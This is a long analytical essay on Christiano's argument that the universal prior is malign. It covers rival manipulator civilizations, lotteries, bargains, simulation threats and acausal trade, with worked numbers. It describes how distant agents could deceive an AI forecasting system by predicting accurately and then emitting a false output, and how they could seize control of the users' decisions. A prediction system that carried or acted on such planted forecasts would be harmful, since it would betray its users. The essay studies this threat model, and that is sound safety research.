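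Competition is a much weaker reason for manipulators not to bother when the inductor's users are deciding what to do with a galaxy. The users' own plans may be worth nothing to any of the manipulators, so all of them can gain at the users' expense. Xu used similar reasoning when a commenter asked how a civilization could know which way to push if many different inductors were running its universe. Xu replied that it can pick one at random, because a hundredth of the resources is better than none.

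### When newcomers stop entering

Christiano replied to X4vier that if manipulators have little weight in total, a newcomer faces little competition and gets a lot of influence. If they already have most of the weight, accepting the objection means accepting that the prior is manipulated. He agreed that returns fall as more civilizations join, which limits how many do, but concluded that civilizations would stop joining only when manipulators had a large majority of the weight.

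Adding rivals to the earlier model tests this. B is still the value of the decision, C the project's cost, k the civilization's odds if it is certain to act, and r its probability of acting. Let R be the rivals' total odds against the intended model, and suppose the newcomer cares no more for what the rivals want than for what the intended model would bring about. Then:

Net gain = B × kr / (1 + R + kr) − rC

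When r is very small, the gain is about r × Bk / (1 + R), so acting with some small probability is worthwhile as long as Bk / (1 + R) is greater than C. Newcomers keep entering until 1 + R reaches Bk/C. The intended model's share of the weight, 1 / (1 + R), has then fallen to C/(Bk).

If Bk/C is 100, entry stops when the intended model has 1% of the weight. If Bk/C is 10, the intended model keeps 10%, and if Bk/C is below 2, it keeps the majority. Suppose a 10-bit lead makes k about 1,000, and the project uses resources worth 600 times as much as the decision. Then Bk/C is about 1.7, and the intended model keeps about 60%.

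Christiano is therefore right that competition alone can't make everyone give up. His "large majority" also requires the project to take few resources compared with the manipulators' lead. A lead of hundreds of bits, as in his camera example, would almost guarantee that, but a lead of 10 bits would not. The model also assumes a steady supply of willing civilizations. If they run out when R is 3, the intended model keeps 25% however large Bk/C is.

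Manipulators also take more weight from the intended model when they are enemies than when they are allies. If a newcomer wants exactly what its rivals want, it takes most of its influence from allies, so it should enter only if Bk / (1 + R)² is greater than C. When Bk/C is 100, entry then stops with the intended model at 10% instead of 1%. If the newcomer instead considers a rival's success as bad as its own would be good, it has an extra reason to enter, and the intended model ends up with about 0.5%.

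### How rivals use up the gain

The table uses the same numbers as the example of a lone civilization (k = 1,000, B = 0.001 and C = 0.01). All the civilizations are alike, and each chooses the probability of acting that is best for itself, given what the others choose. Gains and costs are rounded and given in millionths of one civilization's wealth.

| Civilizations | Each one's probability of acting | Intended model's share | Combined gain | Combined expected cost | Combined net gain |
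|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.9% | 10% | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 980 | 500 | 481 |
| 10 | 0.89% | 1.1% | 989 | 891 | 98 |
| 100 | 0.098% | 1.0% | 990 | 980 | 10 |

A lone civilization gets 90% of the weight and keeps most of what it gains. Ten rivals together get about 99% of the weight, but use up nine tenths of the gain competing for it. Each rival's net gain is about 10 millionths of its wealth, compared with 810 millionths for the lone civilization. X4vier was right that competition leaves little for each manipulator, but the inductor is worse off than with only one manipulator.

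These civilizations have to reach the right level of competition by reasoning alone. In an ordinary economy, firms that enter a crowded market lose money and leave, but a civilization never learns how many rivals it had. If Bk/C is 100 and all the civilizations wrongly believe that R is 200, none of them enters and nothing corrects the mistake. If they all believe that R is 5, too many enter, and most would have been better off not entering.

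### Whether rivals want the same decisions

Xu gives two reasons why a manipulator might face few serious rivals. The first is that a universe's weight falls exponentially with its complexity, so one simple universe may dominate any version of the prior. If the simplest universe with interested inhabitants is 10 bits simpler than the next, those inhabitants can ignore their rivals there.

But there may be no such gap. As with output channels, the number of universes with interested civilizations may double with each extra bit of length. If this continues for 20 lengths, the simplest universe has only 5% of the total weight.

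The second reason is that civilizations with different values care about different decisions, so very few civilizations may both care about a given decision and live in a universe simple enough to give them much influence over it. This is plausible for minor decisions. But if most agents want resources, as Xu expects, nearly all civilizations should want to influence a decision that allocates a whole future's resources. This argument is therefore weakest for the choice of a utility function, where civilizations have the most reason to interfere.

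Rivals can also avoid each other deliberately. In Christiano's story, the civilization considers what others will be trying to influence when it chooses its output channels. Suppose a newcomer values two decisions equally and would have the same odds against the intended model on both. Its rivals' combined odds against that model are 999 to 1 on the first decision and 9 to 1 on the second. A small effort then gains the newcomer 100 times as much on the second. Civilizations that can estimate this will spread out, and decisions that would otherwise have been ignored become worth influencing.

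### Decisions that go to the majority

If the inductor is an agent that picks whichever option looks better, a manipulator's gain isn't proportional to its share of the weight. If 55% of the simulators by weight would punish option A and 45% would punish option B equally harshly, the agent avoids A, and the 55% get everything they wanted from the decision. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a reply in which Wei Dai accepts that different simulators may push Predictoria in many directions. But he thinks Predictoria would have a strong incentive to study how these pushes are distributed, and wouldn't assume that they cancel.

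This makes a crowded contest more attractive to enter. Suppose 100 rivals of equal weight each choose a side at random. They tie about 8% of the time, and a newcomer then decides the outcome. If a coin toss would otherwise settle ties, the newcomer raises its side's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. When the inductor averaged everybody's forecasts, the same newcomer moved the result by only half a percentage point. The chance of a tie shrinks slowly as rivals are added, so a newcomer among 10,000 still adds about 0.4 points.

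However, if Wyeth is right that the rivals' values have something in common, they won't be equally likely to favour either option. If each of the 100 rivals has a 60% chance of favouring option B, ties happen only about 1% of the time, so one more manipulator would rarely change the result, whichever side it joined.

### Taking turns by lottery

Xu also considers the case where 100 universes with equal influence and different preferences try to sway every decision. Each could exert influence with a 1% chance, which would give it a hundredth of the resources in expectation. If the resources are vast enough, this may be worthwhile for all of them.

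If each of the hundred universes independently acts with a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none acts, a 37% chance that exactly one does and a 26% chance that several do. When none acts, the intended model still determines the decision, so each universe's average share of influence is only about 0.63%. Acting with a 3% chance would reduce the probability that none acts to about 5% and raise the average share to 0.95%, but it would triple the resources each universe expects to use. The universes could do better with a shared draw, for example by using distant digits of pi to select one of the hundred, but they would have to agree on a numbered list of members without communicating.

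The scheme works better if each universe has many versions with different draws, because the inductor's forecast combines them all. Suppose there are 100 universes, and each has odds of 1,000 to 1 against the intended model when all its versions act. If only 1% of each universe's versions act, the 100 universes together have odds of 1,000 to 1, and each gets about 1% of the weight, the same share it would get if all the versions acted. The lottery therefore saves 99% of the resources, and no universe loses any noticeable influence.

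But a universe could cheat by always acting while the other 99 keep to their 1% chance, which would get it about half of the weight. Xu expects the universes not to cheat each other, for the same reasons that support functional decision theory. A civilization that decides to cheat should expect everyone who reasons as it does to cheat as well. If all 100 cheat, each still gets 1% of the weight but uses 100 times the resources.

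The protection is weaker if only some of the civilizations reason alike. Suppose a civilization thinks its choice determines what 10 of the other 99 do. If it cheats, 11 civilizations always act, and it gets about 8% of the weight instead of 1%. Cheating is then worthwhile if the whole project uses resources worth less than about 7% of the decision's value. The agreement is therefore least stable when manipulation takes few resources, which is also when the motive to manipulate is strongest.

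### Bargains and compromise values

In Christiano's story, a civilization that finds it has a large advantage over the intended model realizes it is mostly competing with other manipulators. He thought it reasonably likely that such civilizations would bargain early in their history to avoid wasting resources, and would then do only enough to ensure that manipulators as a group had most of the weight.

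In the table's example, ten competing civilizations have a combined net gain of 98. If they acted as one and shared the result equally, they would gain 810, or 81 each instead of about 10. The intended model would also get more weight, 10% instead of 1.1%, because a united group has no reason to use more resources to outdo its own members.

The members also need a forecast they can all support. In the exchange with X4vier, Christiano expected the civilizations to agree to use their influence to serve compromise values, though he knew few people shared his confidence in acausal coordination. Xu similarly suggests that acausal trade could produce collectives that push in one direction, and calls this a more exotic solution than the lottery.

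Suppose the inductor's users are choosing a utility function that will control a million stars. Ten manipulators could promote a function that gives each of them 100,000 stars. A civilization that values every star equally considers this as good as a 10% chance of getting all of them. But if a civilization's utility is the logarithm of one plus the number of stars it gets there, the certain share is about eight times as good. Compromise suits civilizations with diminishing returns much better than a lottery does. Compromise doesn't help much with a single bit, because a bit can't be set halfway between 0 and 1.

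The members have to make the bargain before they learn their weights. A civilization that already knows it has 90% of the manipulators' weight has little reason to accept a tenth of the stars. It might accept before finding this out, when it could as easily turn out to be one of the weak members. An updateless civilization could still keep such a bargain after learning its weight. The members could instead divide the stars in proportion to weight, but then they would all have to calculate the weights.

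Rivals can also live in the same universe. A commenter under Xu's post argued that intelligent beings mostly care about what distinguishes them from their neighbours, and expected an "intergalactic war" over what string to output. Xu replied that exponential decay and acausal trade make such a war unlikely. The argument from exponential decay doesn't apply well to neighbours, because factions in one universe share the same laws and starting pattern, and differ only in the output channels they control. But they don't need acausal trade, since they can meet, sign ordinary contracts and divide the channels.

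### Whether manipulators can reason about each other

Wyeth lists as an obstacle that if there are several Adversarias, they may have to coordinate, which could be difficult because computable universes don't have access to an oracle for the universal prior. To know R exactly, a civilization would have to find every rival among infinitely many programs and add up their weights. The rivals' decisions also depend on what they expect this civilization to do. If two civilizations each tried to simulate the other completely before deciding, neither would finish.

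A civilization can often decide whether to enter from a rough estimate of R. If Bk/C is 100, it should enter even if it knows only that R is between 5 and 50. A bargain requires much more knowledge, because each member has to work out who the other members are, what they want, how they would divide the gain and whether they would keep their word. Veedrac, another commenter under Xu's post, discussed superrational agents, which expect similar reasoners to choose as they do. Veedrac thought they might coordinate on manipulating a very small fraction of worlds, though this would be hard and would matter only to those worlds.

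If Wyeth is right that manipulators can't model each other well, they lose the savings from a bargain but may still have reason to compete. In the table, ten civilizations that can't bargain still take about 99% of the weight, although even this assumes they can guess how many of them there are.

### Captured universes as new competitors

A manipulator's weight may also grow as it succeeds, if the universes it captures join the effort, as Xu suggests. A million captured universes would double the manipulator's original weight even if each added only a millionth of it.

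Recursion helps the strongest manipulator against its rivals mainly when decisions go to the majority. Suppose two manipulators have weights of 60 and 40, and the universes they can capture have a total weight of 100. If each captures universes in proportion to its weight, the new totals are 120 and 80, and the larger one's share stays at 60%. If the larger one wins every decision, the totals are 160 and 40, and its share rises to 80%.

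Manipulation could also reduce the number of competitors. If a civilization uses the prior for important decisions and another captures it early enough, it never becomes a manipulator with goals of its own. But a civilization that understands the prior well enough to manipulate others would probably distrust it too, so the victims are more likely to be naive civilizations that wouldn't have been serious rivals.

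### Counting manipulators and targets

A reviewer of Xu's post complains that verbal arguments make it hard to compare two numbers. The first is how many universes full of agents with preferences have programs shorter than some length m. The second is how many people who use the prior to make decisions live in programs shorter than some length n. The reviewer thinks that these are the central questions, that none of the post's counterarguments addresses them, and that even a rough estimate would help.

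The manipulators' influence on each decision depends on the ratio of manipulators to decisions. Suppose a manipulator that puts all its weight on one decision outweighs the intended model 1,000 to 1, and a million such manipulators each divide their weight equally among a billion equally attractive decisions. Together they put a thousandth of one manipulator's full weight on each decision, which equals the weight of the intended model. With a trillion decisions, the manipulators would have only about 0.1% of the weight on each.

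Suppose there are a billion manipulators and only a million decisions. The manipulators have odds of a million to one on every decision, but each gets only about a thousandth of one decision's value. If the project uses resources worth one whole decision, a manipulator that acts with certainty uses more than it gains, so the manipulators should act less often. By the entry condition, they would stop cutting back when their total odds had fallen to about 1,000 to 1, which still gives them 99.9% of the weight. A surplus of manipulators therefore mostly wastes their resources and does little to protect inductors, although a shortage can protect them.

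Veedrac objects that civilizations trying to interfere with as many worlds as possible would run out of room, and that most attempts at manipulation would miss. But manipulators can concentrate on the few decisions that matter most to them.

An unweighted count of programs below a length cutoff would also be misleading. About half of all bit strings of up to 100 bits are exactly 100 bits long, so the count would mostly reflect the longest programs, which have the least influence. The totals also depend on the choice of universal machine. The reviewer points out that manipulators and their targets both need universes that allow huge computations, so they might exist in the same programs. Each universe that supplied manipulators would then supply targets too, and a longer list of universes might not change the ratio much.

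## Manipulation compared with acausal trade and other strategies across universes

Manipulation may not be the best use of a civilization's resources, even if it has no rivals. If the civilization cares about other universes, it could also seek their inhabitants' willing cooperation. They might cooperate because it does something for them in return, or because they reason as it does.

A civilization that would manipulate an inductor which only estimates its behaviour is also well placed to trade acausally. It already cares about places it can't reach and chooses actions for what they imply about those places. Much of its research into who lives in other universes would also help it find trading partners. Manipulation therefore competes with trade and other alternatives for the same resources.

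### Acausal trade

In acausal trade, as LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* describes it, two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They need no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists. Kosoy's example of two agents who grow each other's fruit is a trade of this kind.

Each side in an acausal trade would prefer to receive the benefit and give nothing. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes the usual remedy: each side helps only if the other does. This creates the same loop as when two manipulators try to simulate each other before deciding. Programs that know each other's source code can sometimes escape the loop and cooperate.

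The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that proofs work better here than simulations inside simulations. Suppose each side follows the rule of cooperating if it can prove the statement "if our cooperation is provable, then we cooperate." A short theorem called Payor's lemma shows that both sides will then cooperate. If they could prove that they cooperate, they could also prove the weaker statement in the rule, since a true statement stays true when a condition is put in front of it. The rule would then make them cooperate. This reasoning proves that they cooperate if their cooperation is provable, which is the statement the rule requires, so both cooperate.

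The lemma assumes that each side knows the other's rule. A civilization can't inspect the source code of people in another universe, so it would have to infer their rule from a general theory of how civilizations think, or simulate them. Tom Davidson's *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* suggests that traders would especially want to simulate worlds like ours at the point just before those worlds can make binding deals. The simulations would show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Davidson adds that people who run such simulations for entertainment would sell what they learned to traders in their own universe. One reader found this argument weak because people produce information useful to others far more often than they sell it.

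Another reader thought that free-riding might destroy the trade. There are too many civilizations to simulate them all, so a trader can only simulate a sample and rely on statistics. A civilization outside the sample benefits whether or not it gives anything. Davidson replied that if each civilization simulates a million others, each is also simulated about a million times, so traders could reward only those they had seen being generous to the civilizations in their own samples.

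This could work indirectly, with one civilization helping a second because it had seen the second help a third. Civilizations couldn't rely on direct exchange between pairs, because if there are a trillion civilizations and each picks a million at random, the chance that two particular ones pick each other is one in a trillion. Davidson also suggested that simulators could insert their own universe into the simulations that their simulated civilizations run, so that each side sees the other.

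The second reader argued that nobody can be very sure acausal trade happens at all, because every known decision theory has serious flaws. Davidson answered that several decision theories seem to allow some form of it, and that a few powerful agents following one of them would be enough for trade to happen. The reader wasn't reassured, because people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas. The same doubt applies to manipulating an inductor that merely estimates what civilizations do, so the doubt gives a civilization little reason to prefer manipulation to trade.

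### Cooperation through correlated decisions

Oesterheld proposes a kind of cooperation in which nobody has to model a particular partner. He starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate get the same letter, which lets each of them either add $2 to every other player's winnings or add $5 to their own. Whatever the others do, a player does better by taking the $5. But if everyone takes it, each gets only $5, whereas each would get 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone gave. A player who knows that the others think the same way can expect them to give if he does. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

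Oesterheld argues that civilizations in a multiverse are in a similar position. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering remains. With the same resources, they could produce 1 more unit of what they value or 100 units of what others value, such as art and science. Elsewhere, someone who cares about art might live in a world full of art and misery, and could relieve the misery with little loss of art. If both reason the same way and both help, each gains much more than they give up.

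His example calculation assumes that all the agents' decisions match perfectly. Each can produce s units of value for itself, or h units for each of n others chosen at random. If everyone helps, each agent can expect help from n others, so helping is better whenever nh is greater than s. An agent's own values then get no priority over anyone else's.

Weaker correlations raise the threshold. If two agents make the same choice 80% of the time, the link strength d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and help must be worth more than 5/3 of what the helper gives up. Oesterheld expects most links to be much weaker than this, but thinks their number makes up for their weakness. If one civilization's cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, it can expect 10 million more cooperators.

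Weak links are most useful when one act benefits many value systems at once. With d = 0.01 and n = 1,000, an act is worthwhile if each recipient gains more than a tenth of what the giver gave up. With n = 1, the recipient would have to gain more than 100 times what the giver gave up. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, published in 2026 by the research organization Forethought, recommends encouraging this kind of cooperation as one way to fund things that many moral views favour. It describes the free-rider problem as surprisingly hard to escape through voluntary agreement.

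Hofstadter's results give some reason to doubt that many people reason this way. When he ran a version of the game with friends and colleagues, 14 of the 20 took the money for themselves. Some of the six who gave had other motives, such as not wanting a magazine to report that they hadn't. Oesterheld also cites experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Players defected 97% of the time when they knew the other had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 63% when they didn't know the other's choice. They may have defected less in the last case because they treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's, though the standard explanation is that they were irrational. Oesterheld doubts that people have strong acausal intuitions in everyday life.

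The learning model in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives some support to the idea that more capable agents would cooperate. In the model, agents who regard themselves as part of the world they predict can settle on cooperating with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium in ordinary game theory, because either player could do better by changing only their own choice. But agents in the model learn from experience, and a civilization never finds out what its partners did. The results also get much weaker when agents are unsure what rewards the others receive, as distant civilizations would be.

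### Help for those who can't return it

Oesterheld's cooperators may help people who can do nothing for them. In one of his examples, Luca believes that computation can't produce consciousness, so he doesn't care what happens in computable universes, and their inhabitants can't give him anything he wants. But they care about his universe, and he can help them while giving up little. Oesterheld thinks Luca should help, because his decision makes it more likely that others will help him, including some he could never help.

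This bears on Christiano's manipulators because they live in simple universes. Oesterheld argues that in a universe with complicated laws, the hypothesis that many universes exist can be simpler than the hypothesis that only one does. In a universe as simple as the Game of Life, the opposite may be true. The inhabitants of the simplest universes, who would have the most influence over the prior, may therefore have the least reason to believe that there is anyone to influence. Oesterheld thinks that superrational people in complicated universes should help them anyway, provided the simple universes' inhabitants are superrational among themselves. A civilization in a simple universe could then get some of what it wants in other universes without writing to an output channel.

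Oesterheld lists five conditions for joining this kind of cooperation. An agent must care about the state of the world, and in particular about parts of the multiverse where others might cooperate. Others must be able to work out the agent's values and help fulfill them. Everyone must also be better off if they all compromise.

Cooperation requires much less precise knowledge than manipulation. A manipulator that gets one bit of a sensor's record wrong loses that channel, whereas a cooperator that slightly misjudges one species' values may still benefit another species. Oesterheld points out that this depends on how values are distributed. If civilizations' values form a few small clusters with nothing in between, a cooperator that slightly misjudges them may benefit nobody.

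### How much a bargain is worth

Two sides that cooperate still have to settle how much each should give. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem. In an example derived from Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice gets 1 unit of value from each unit that either of them spends on her. Bob has diminishing returns, and the value he gets from each person's spending on him is the square root of twice the amount. If each spends everything on themselves, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If Alice instead spends 2 on Bob, and Bob spends 3 on Alice, she gets 11 and he gets 4.

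Many other divisions would benefit both. One standard way to choose among them, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of the two gains, which here gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. Treutlein thinks it could be an obvious choice for agents who can't communicate, because it follows from plausible principles. He doesn't know whether an agent who chooses it can justify inferring that similar agents will too.

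The gains shrink quickly when civilizations doubt that they have partners. Treutlein models two types of civilization with different values, each of which thinks most others may be of its own type. The table shows how much more each type gets under the Nash solution than if everyone pursued only their own values.

| Belief that another civilization is of the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units each |
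|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

With square-root returns, reducing the belief in the other type's existence from 50% to 10% reduces the gain by a factor of almost 70. A civilization that doubts the other type exists expects less from it and therefore gives it less, which Armstrong calls a double decrease. Logarithmic returns soften the effect because even a small gift is worth a lot to the recipient.

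If an inductor's users have never thought about other universes, they give trading partners there a probability near zero, so a civilization in one of those universes can hardly trade with them. It could still manipulate them, because the inductor may give the civilization's program a large weight without their knowing.

Bargains can also hurt people who aren't part of them. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 when each pursues their own aims. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating, but the third then gets only 5. If two civilizations agree on what to do with an inductor's universe, its users could lose out like the third player.

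### Simulating the decision-maker

A civilization can also simulate someone facing an important decision and reward or punish the simulated copy. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, Matolcsi argues that this is the essential part of Christiano's argument. An oracle that thinks it is probably in such a simulation will predict what the simulators would show it, as in his story about the war with the aliens.

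The simulations may not take much computing, because they can leave out nearly everything except the oracle. When a farmer in the story protests at losing his home to the aliens, the oracle answers that he probably doesn't exist beyond the one sentence it heard him speak. The farmer has good evidence against being in a simulation built for oracles, since nobody would need to simulate his life in detail. But the oracle doesn't have that evidence, because a simulation containing only the farmer's sentence would look the same to it.

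Matolcsi thinks most of the questions about short programs are unnecessary. In Christiano's version, the simulators may run a single simulation, which gets a lot of weight because it sits in an easily described place in a simple universe. In Matolcsi's version, the simulators can live in a universe much like ours and gain influence by running many simulations. Matolcsi's method therefore suits a civilization with a huge amount of computing power but no simple output channel. The target must suspect it is in a simulation and care more about the likely result than about how much is at stake.

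Critics of the prior argument could accept this version and still reject Christiano's, since this one relies on the number of copies where Christiano's relies on program length. But the copies have to outnumber the real decision-makers by whatever measure the oracle uses, and Matolcsi concedes that there is no agreed way to count them in an infinite universe. His simpler argument avoids the problem of finding an output channel, but it has to assume some way of counting.

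The same simulations could also help a civilization trade, because watching simulated decision-makers teaches it who keeps agreements as well as whom it could threaten. Matolcsi suspects that a significant part of humanity's influence comes from large simulations whose results the simulators take seriously because of acausal trade. He thinks people should therefore survive the present period of danger, show that they are worth trading with and avoid irreversibly destroying other species and cultures.

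### Norms among distant civilizations

Critch doubts that trading in pairs is the best way to deal with distant civilizations. He argues that it would be more efficient to work out what they value in general and produce that, so that many of them reward it at once. Civilizations could also agree on norms that rule out some kinds of behaviour, and refuse to trade with anyone who breaks them. He thinks humans have long been doing something like this in moral philosophy.

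He thinks the norms most likely to be widespread are about boundaries, such as the skin around a body, the fence around a garden or the causal separation between two civilizations. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it. He says, for example, that someone who can affect another's beliefs should give them true and helpful ones, and that civilizations in separate universes should get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves or other artifacts.

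Both norms forbid what Christiano's manipulators do. A false forecast puts a harmful belief in the inductor's model, and a civilization that uses a company's software to create its own members crosses a boundary without permission. If most civilizations with short programs accepted these norms, few would manipulate inductors. But Critch doesn't think the norms are self-enforcing. Humans often break them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey them.

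A powerful civilization may also see little advantage in them. If it knows that nobody can cross its boundaries, it gives up opportunities by following them and gets no protection in return. Armstrong discusses a more demanding idea, in which agents keep to an ideal agreement among all possible agents, with a universal prior over their values, and disregard their own existence. When judging the agreement, a powerful civilization would then consider that it might have been weak. It would also have obligations to agents who exist nowhere and can never reciprocate, which is a lot to ask of any agent that isn't already updateless.

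### The strategies side by side

| Strategy | Who must reason about whom | Does the other side gain? | Does it need a mistaken prior? | What the civilization pays | If the other side refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating forecasts | It predicts the inductor's data, and the inductor estimates what it writes | No | Yes, one that gives the true model too little weight | Research, simulation and work on its channels | It wastes the effort unless it foresaw the refusal |
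| Simulating decision-makers | It simulates the target, and the target suspects this | Only if the reward is real and large enough | No, but a mistaken prior makes the target cheaper to influence | Many simulations, plus any rewards | It wastes the simulations, and must punish the copies or drop the threat |
| Acausal trade | Each predicts the other | Yes | No | Resources at home for the partner's values | It keeps those resources |
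| Correlated cooperation | Each considers how similar agents decide | Yes, on average | No | Resources at home for many others' values | It still helps other cooperators |
| Shared norms | Each considers what most civilizations would accept | Yes, on average | No | Opportunities that the norms forbid | It may refuse to trade with the violator |

### Manipulation as a bad trade

In 2025, a commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggested that manipulation is itself an acausal trade, on terms that are bad for the inductor. The commenter worried that a mistaken prior would make an agent accept too little. In the commenter's view, simulators who promise a reward would be offering a deal if the universal prior were correct, but the same offer is a scam if the prior gives their universe too much weight.

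Suppose again that the prior gives the civilization's universe 1,024 times the weight of the inductor's own, and that the two universes are the same size. An inductor that cares about universes in proportion to these weights would trade all of its own universe for any share of the civilization's above 1/1,024. If the civilization uses the same weights, it values the inductor's universe at 1/1,024 of its own, so no trade benefits both. If it cares about the two universes equally, it could offer 1% of its universe for all of the inductor's, and each side would value what it got far more than what it gave up.

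Trades like this one depend on the two sides weighting universes differently. Whether the inductor has lost anything depends on what its weights mean. If they estimate how real each universe is, an inductor with wrong estimates has been cheated. If they only express how much it cares about each universe, as in one of Wei Dai's interpretations, they can't be wrong, and the deal is fair by the inductor's own values.

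The users may still have lost a great deal. They probably chose a universal machine because it was convenient, without meaning to care 1,024 times as much about somebody else's universe. The device then trades away something of theirs for a reward they don't want. This describes the problem better than the commenter's account does, because it doesn't require anyone to know the correct prior.

Manipulation resembles trade only when the inductor acts on an offer. Suppose a manipulator predicts accurately until a forecasting device gives its predictions high weight, then outputs a false bit. It has made the users no offer and given them nothing in return, so this is closer to fraud than to hard bargaining.

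The commenter thought the danger extends well beyond Solomonoff induction, because any prior that is wrong by a few orders of magnitude gives too much weight to some universes, simple or complicated, and somebody there may notice and exploit the error. Wyeth agreed that other priors could have the problem, but expected the obstacles he had listed for Adversaria to protect many of them too. He also noted that threats may stay credible for longer than promises, because an agent that obeys never learns whether the punishment was real.

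The commenter eventually agreed with Wyeth that this probably won't happen in practice, but for a different reason. The commenter expected the first superintelligent systems to reason informally, as people do, and to have enough common sense not to fall for such offers. Later systems would formalize their reasoning only after thinking about malign priors. If so, few agents are worth cheating, and the capable ones would accept only fair trades.

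### When a trader would still manipulate

A civilization that can trade may still manipulate targets that can't trade. A forecasting device has no preferences to satisfy, and its users may never have considered that someone in another universe might want something from them. Another commenter under Wyeth's post suggested that Adversaria could choose targets based on their behaviour. People who try to extract a plan for safe superintelligence directly from an inductor may not be very smart, so taking over their world might need far fewer resources. Adversaria could still trade with more careful people elsewhere.

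A civilization might also choose manipulation because trade would get it only a share of the other universe. Suppose a civilization values stars in both universes equally, and a project that uses 1,000 of its stars gives it a 10% chance of controlling a million stars in the other universe. On average, it gains 99,000 stars after subtracting the 1,000 it used. If a fair trade with the same people gains it 10,000, manipulation looks almost ten times as good. A civilization with steeply diminishing returns might prefer the trade, since a guaranteed 1% of a universe could give it most of what it wants there.

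Some values make trade impossible. If a civilization wants a universe to contain no trace of its owners' way of life, the owners can't grant that and keep anything for themselves. Oesterheld's fifth condition then fails, and the civilization can only use force or manipulation, or do nothing.

A civilization might also threaten manipulation to get better terms in a trade. Treutlein gives a game in which two players get 3 units each if they don't bargain. One of them could threaten an action that leaves it with 2 and the other with −3. If both treat that outcome as the alternative to an agreement, the Nash solution gives the threatened player only 2.5, less than the 3 it would get without bargaining. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to such threats, and that threats are probably even less relevant between universes than in ordinary bargaining. If he is right, the civilization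 would gain nothing by threatening, though it might still want to manipulate people for the direct benefit.

### Whether manipulation would cost it partners

Manipulating inductors could lose a civilization potential partners in acausal trade, much as a reputation for cheating drives partners away in ordinary life. No signal passes between universes, so these partners can't hear about the manipulation. But they decide whether to trade by predicting what kind of civilization they are dealing with, and they would predict its policy of manipulation too.

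The more trading partners a civilization has, the more it risks losing by manipulating. Suppose trade with each partner gains the civilization 10,000 stars, and one manipulation project gains it 99,000. With 20 partners, trade is worth 200,000 stars, so manipulation is worthwhile unless it causes about half of them to withdraw. With 1,000 partners, trade is worth 10 million stars, and losing only 1% of the partners would cancel the gain from manipulation.

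In Davidson's scheme, traders reward the civilizations they see being generous. They would watch simulated versions of a civilization and could exclude it if it cheated. Even if nobody watched, a civilization that cheated could lose partners because their decisions are correlated with its own. Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperation can't be gamed, for the same reason that discourages cheating in Xu's lottery. He imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The other players have equally good reasons to make exceptions for themselves, so Dennis's reasoning makes it more likely that everyone defects.

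A manipulator could answer that its victims aren't part of the arrangement. Oesterheld allows cooperators to leave out agents who don't cooperate superrationally, because that rule puts no cooperator at risk. The users of a forecasting device might fall into this group. If so, a civilization could manipulate them and still expect every cooperator to treat it well.

Cooperators may care about those they leave out, which weakens this answer. Oesterheld points out that young children, animals and most philosophers don't reason superrationally, and that he cares about their welfare anyway. A civilization that takes over a universe full of naive users harms every partner who values those users' lives. It would have to count that harm when working out what its partners want, just as it counts the art or happiness it produces for them.

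A manipulator might also hold back because it is uncertain about its own position. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a civilization meets a much weaker one that it could easily destroy. Many civilizations conceal themselves, so the stronger one doesn't know whether an even stronger one will someday face the same choice about it. If it and that civilization make decisions in similar enough ways, it has a reason to spare the weaker one. A manipulator whose universe has a very short program has less to fear, because it can work out that few universes are simpler.

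A civilization that manipulates inductors with only a small probability would be hard to catch by observation. If it does so in 1% of its versions, a partner who simulates one version at random will see nothing wrong 99% of the time. But a partner who can prove things about its policy, as in Critch's account, would discover the manipulation however rare it is.

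## How probable the motive has to be

Many civilizations may decide that trade is better than manipulation, that manipulation takes too many resources, or that other universes don't matter to them. Christiano's argument can still hold if many civilizations decline, because the manipulators' weight in the prior falls only in proportion to the share that still act. That share can be smaller if the manipulators have a larger lead over the honest hypotheses.

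### One chance in 1,000

In 2016 Christiano wrote that nobody can predict exactly what a civilization will do, but that it is much easier to put a lower limit on the probability of a particular act. If our own civilization has a plausible motive for doing something, there is a non-negligible chance that it will. A strategy that a civilization has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting adds only about 10 bits to the description of the manipulators' program, which he called "significant but not a huge deal". He thought strategies like manipulating the prior were quite a bit more likely than that.

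Cohen agreed that 10 bits is little compared with the full description of a world like ours, but warned against treating it as negligible, because the forecast depends on the difference in length between two programs. Suppose the manipulators' program takes 5,000 bits and the intended model takes 5,008. The manipulators then have 99.6% of the combined weight. Adding 10 bits to their program lengthens it by only 0.2%, but makes it 2 bits longer than the intended model and reduces their share to 20%.

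The table shows the manipulators' share of the combined weight for three sizes of lead. Each lead is the one they would have if every civilization acted.

| Share of civilizations that act | Cost in bits | Lead of 10 bits | Lead of 20 bits | Lead of 30 bits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 51% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 0.1% | 51% | 99.9% |
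| 1 in a billion | 30 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 52% |
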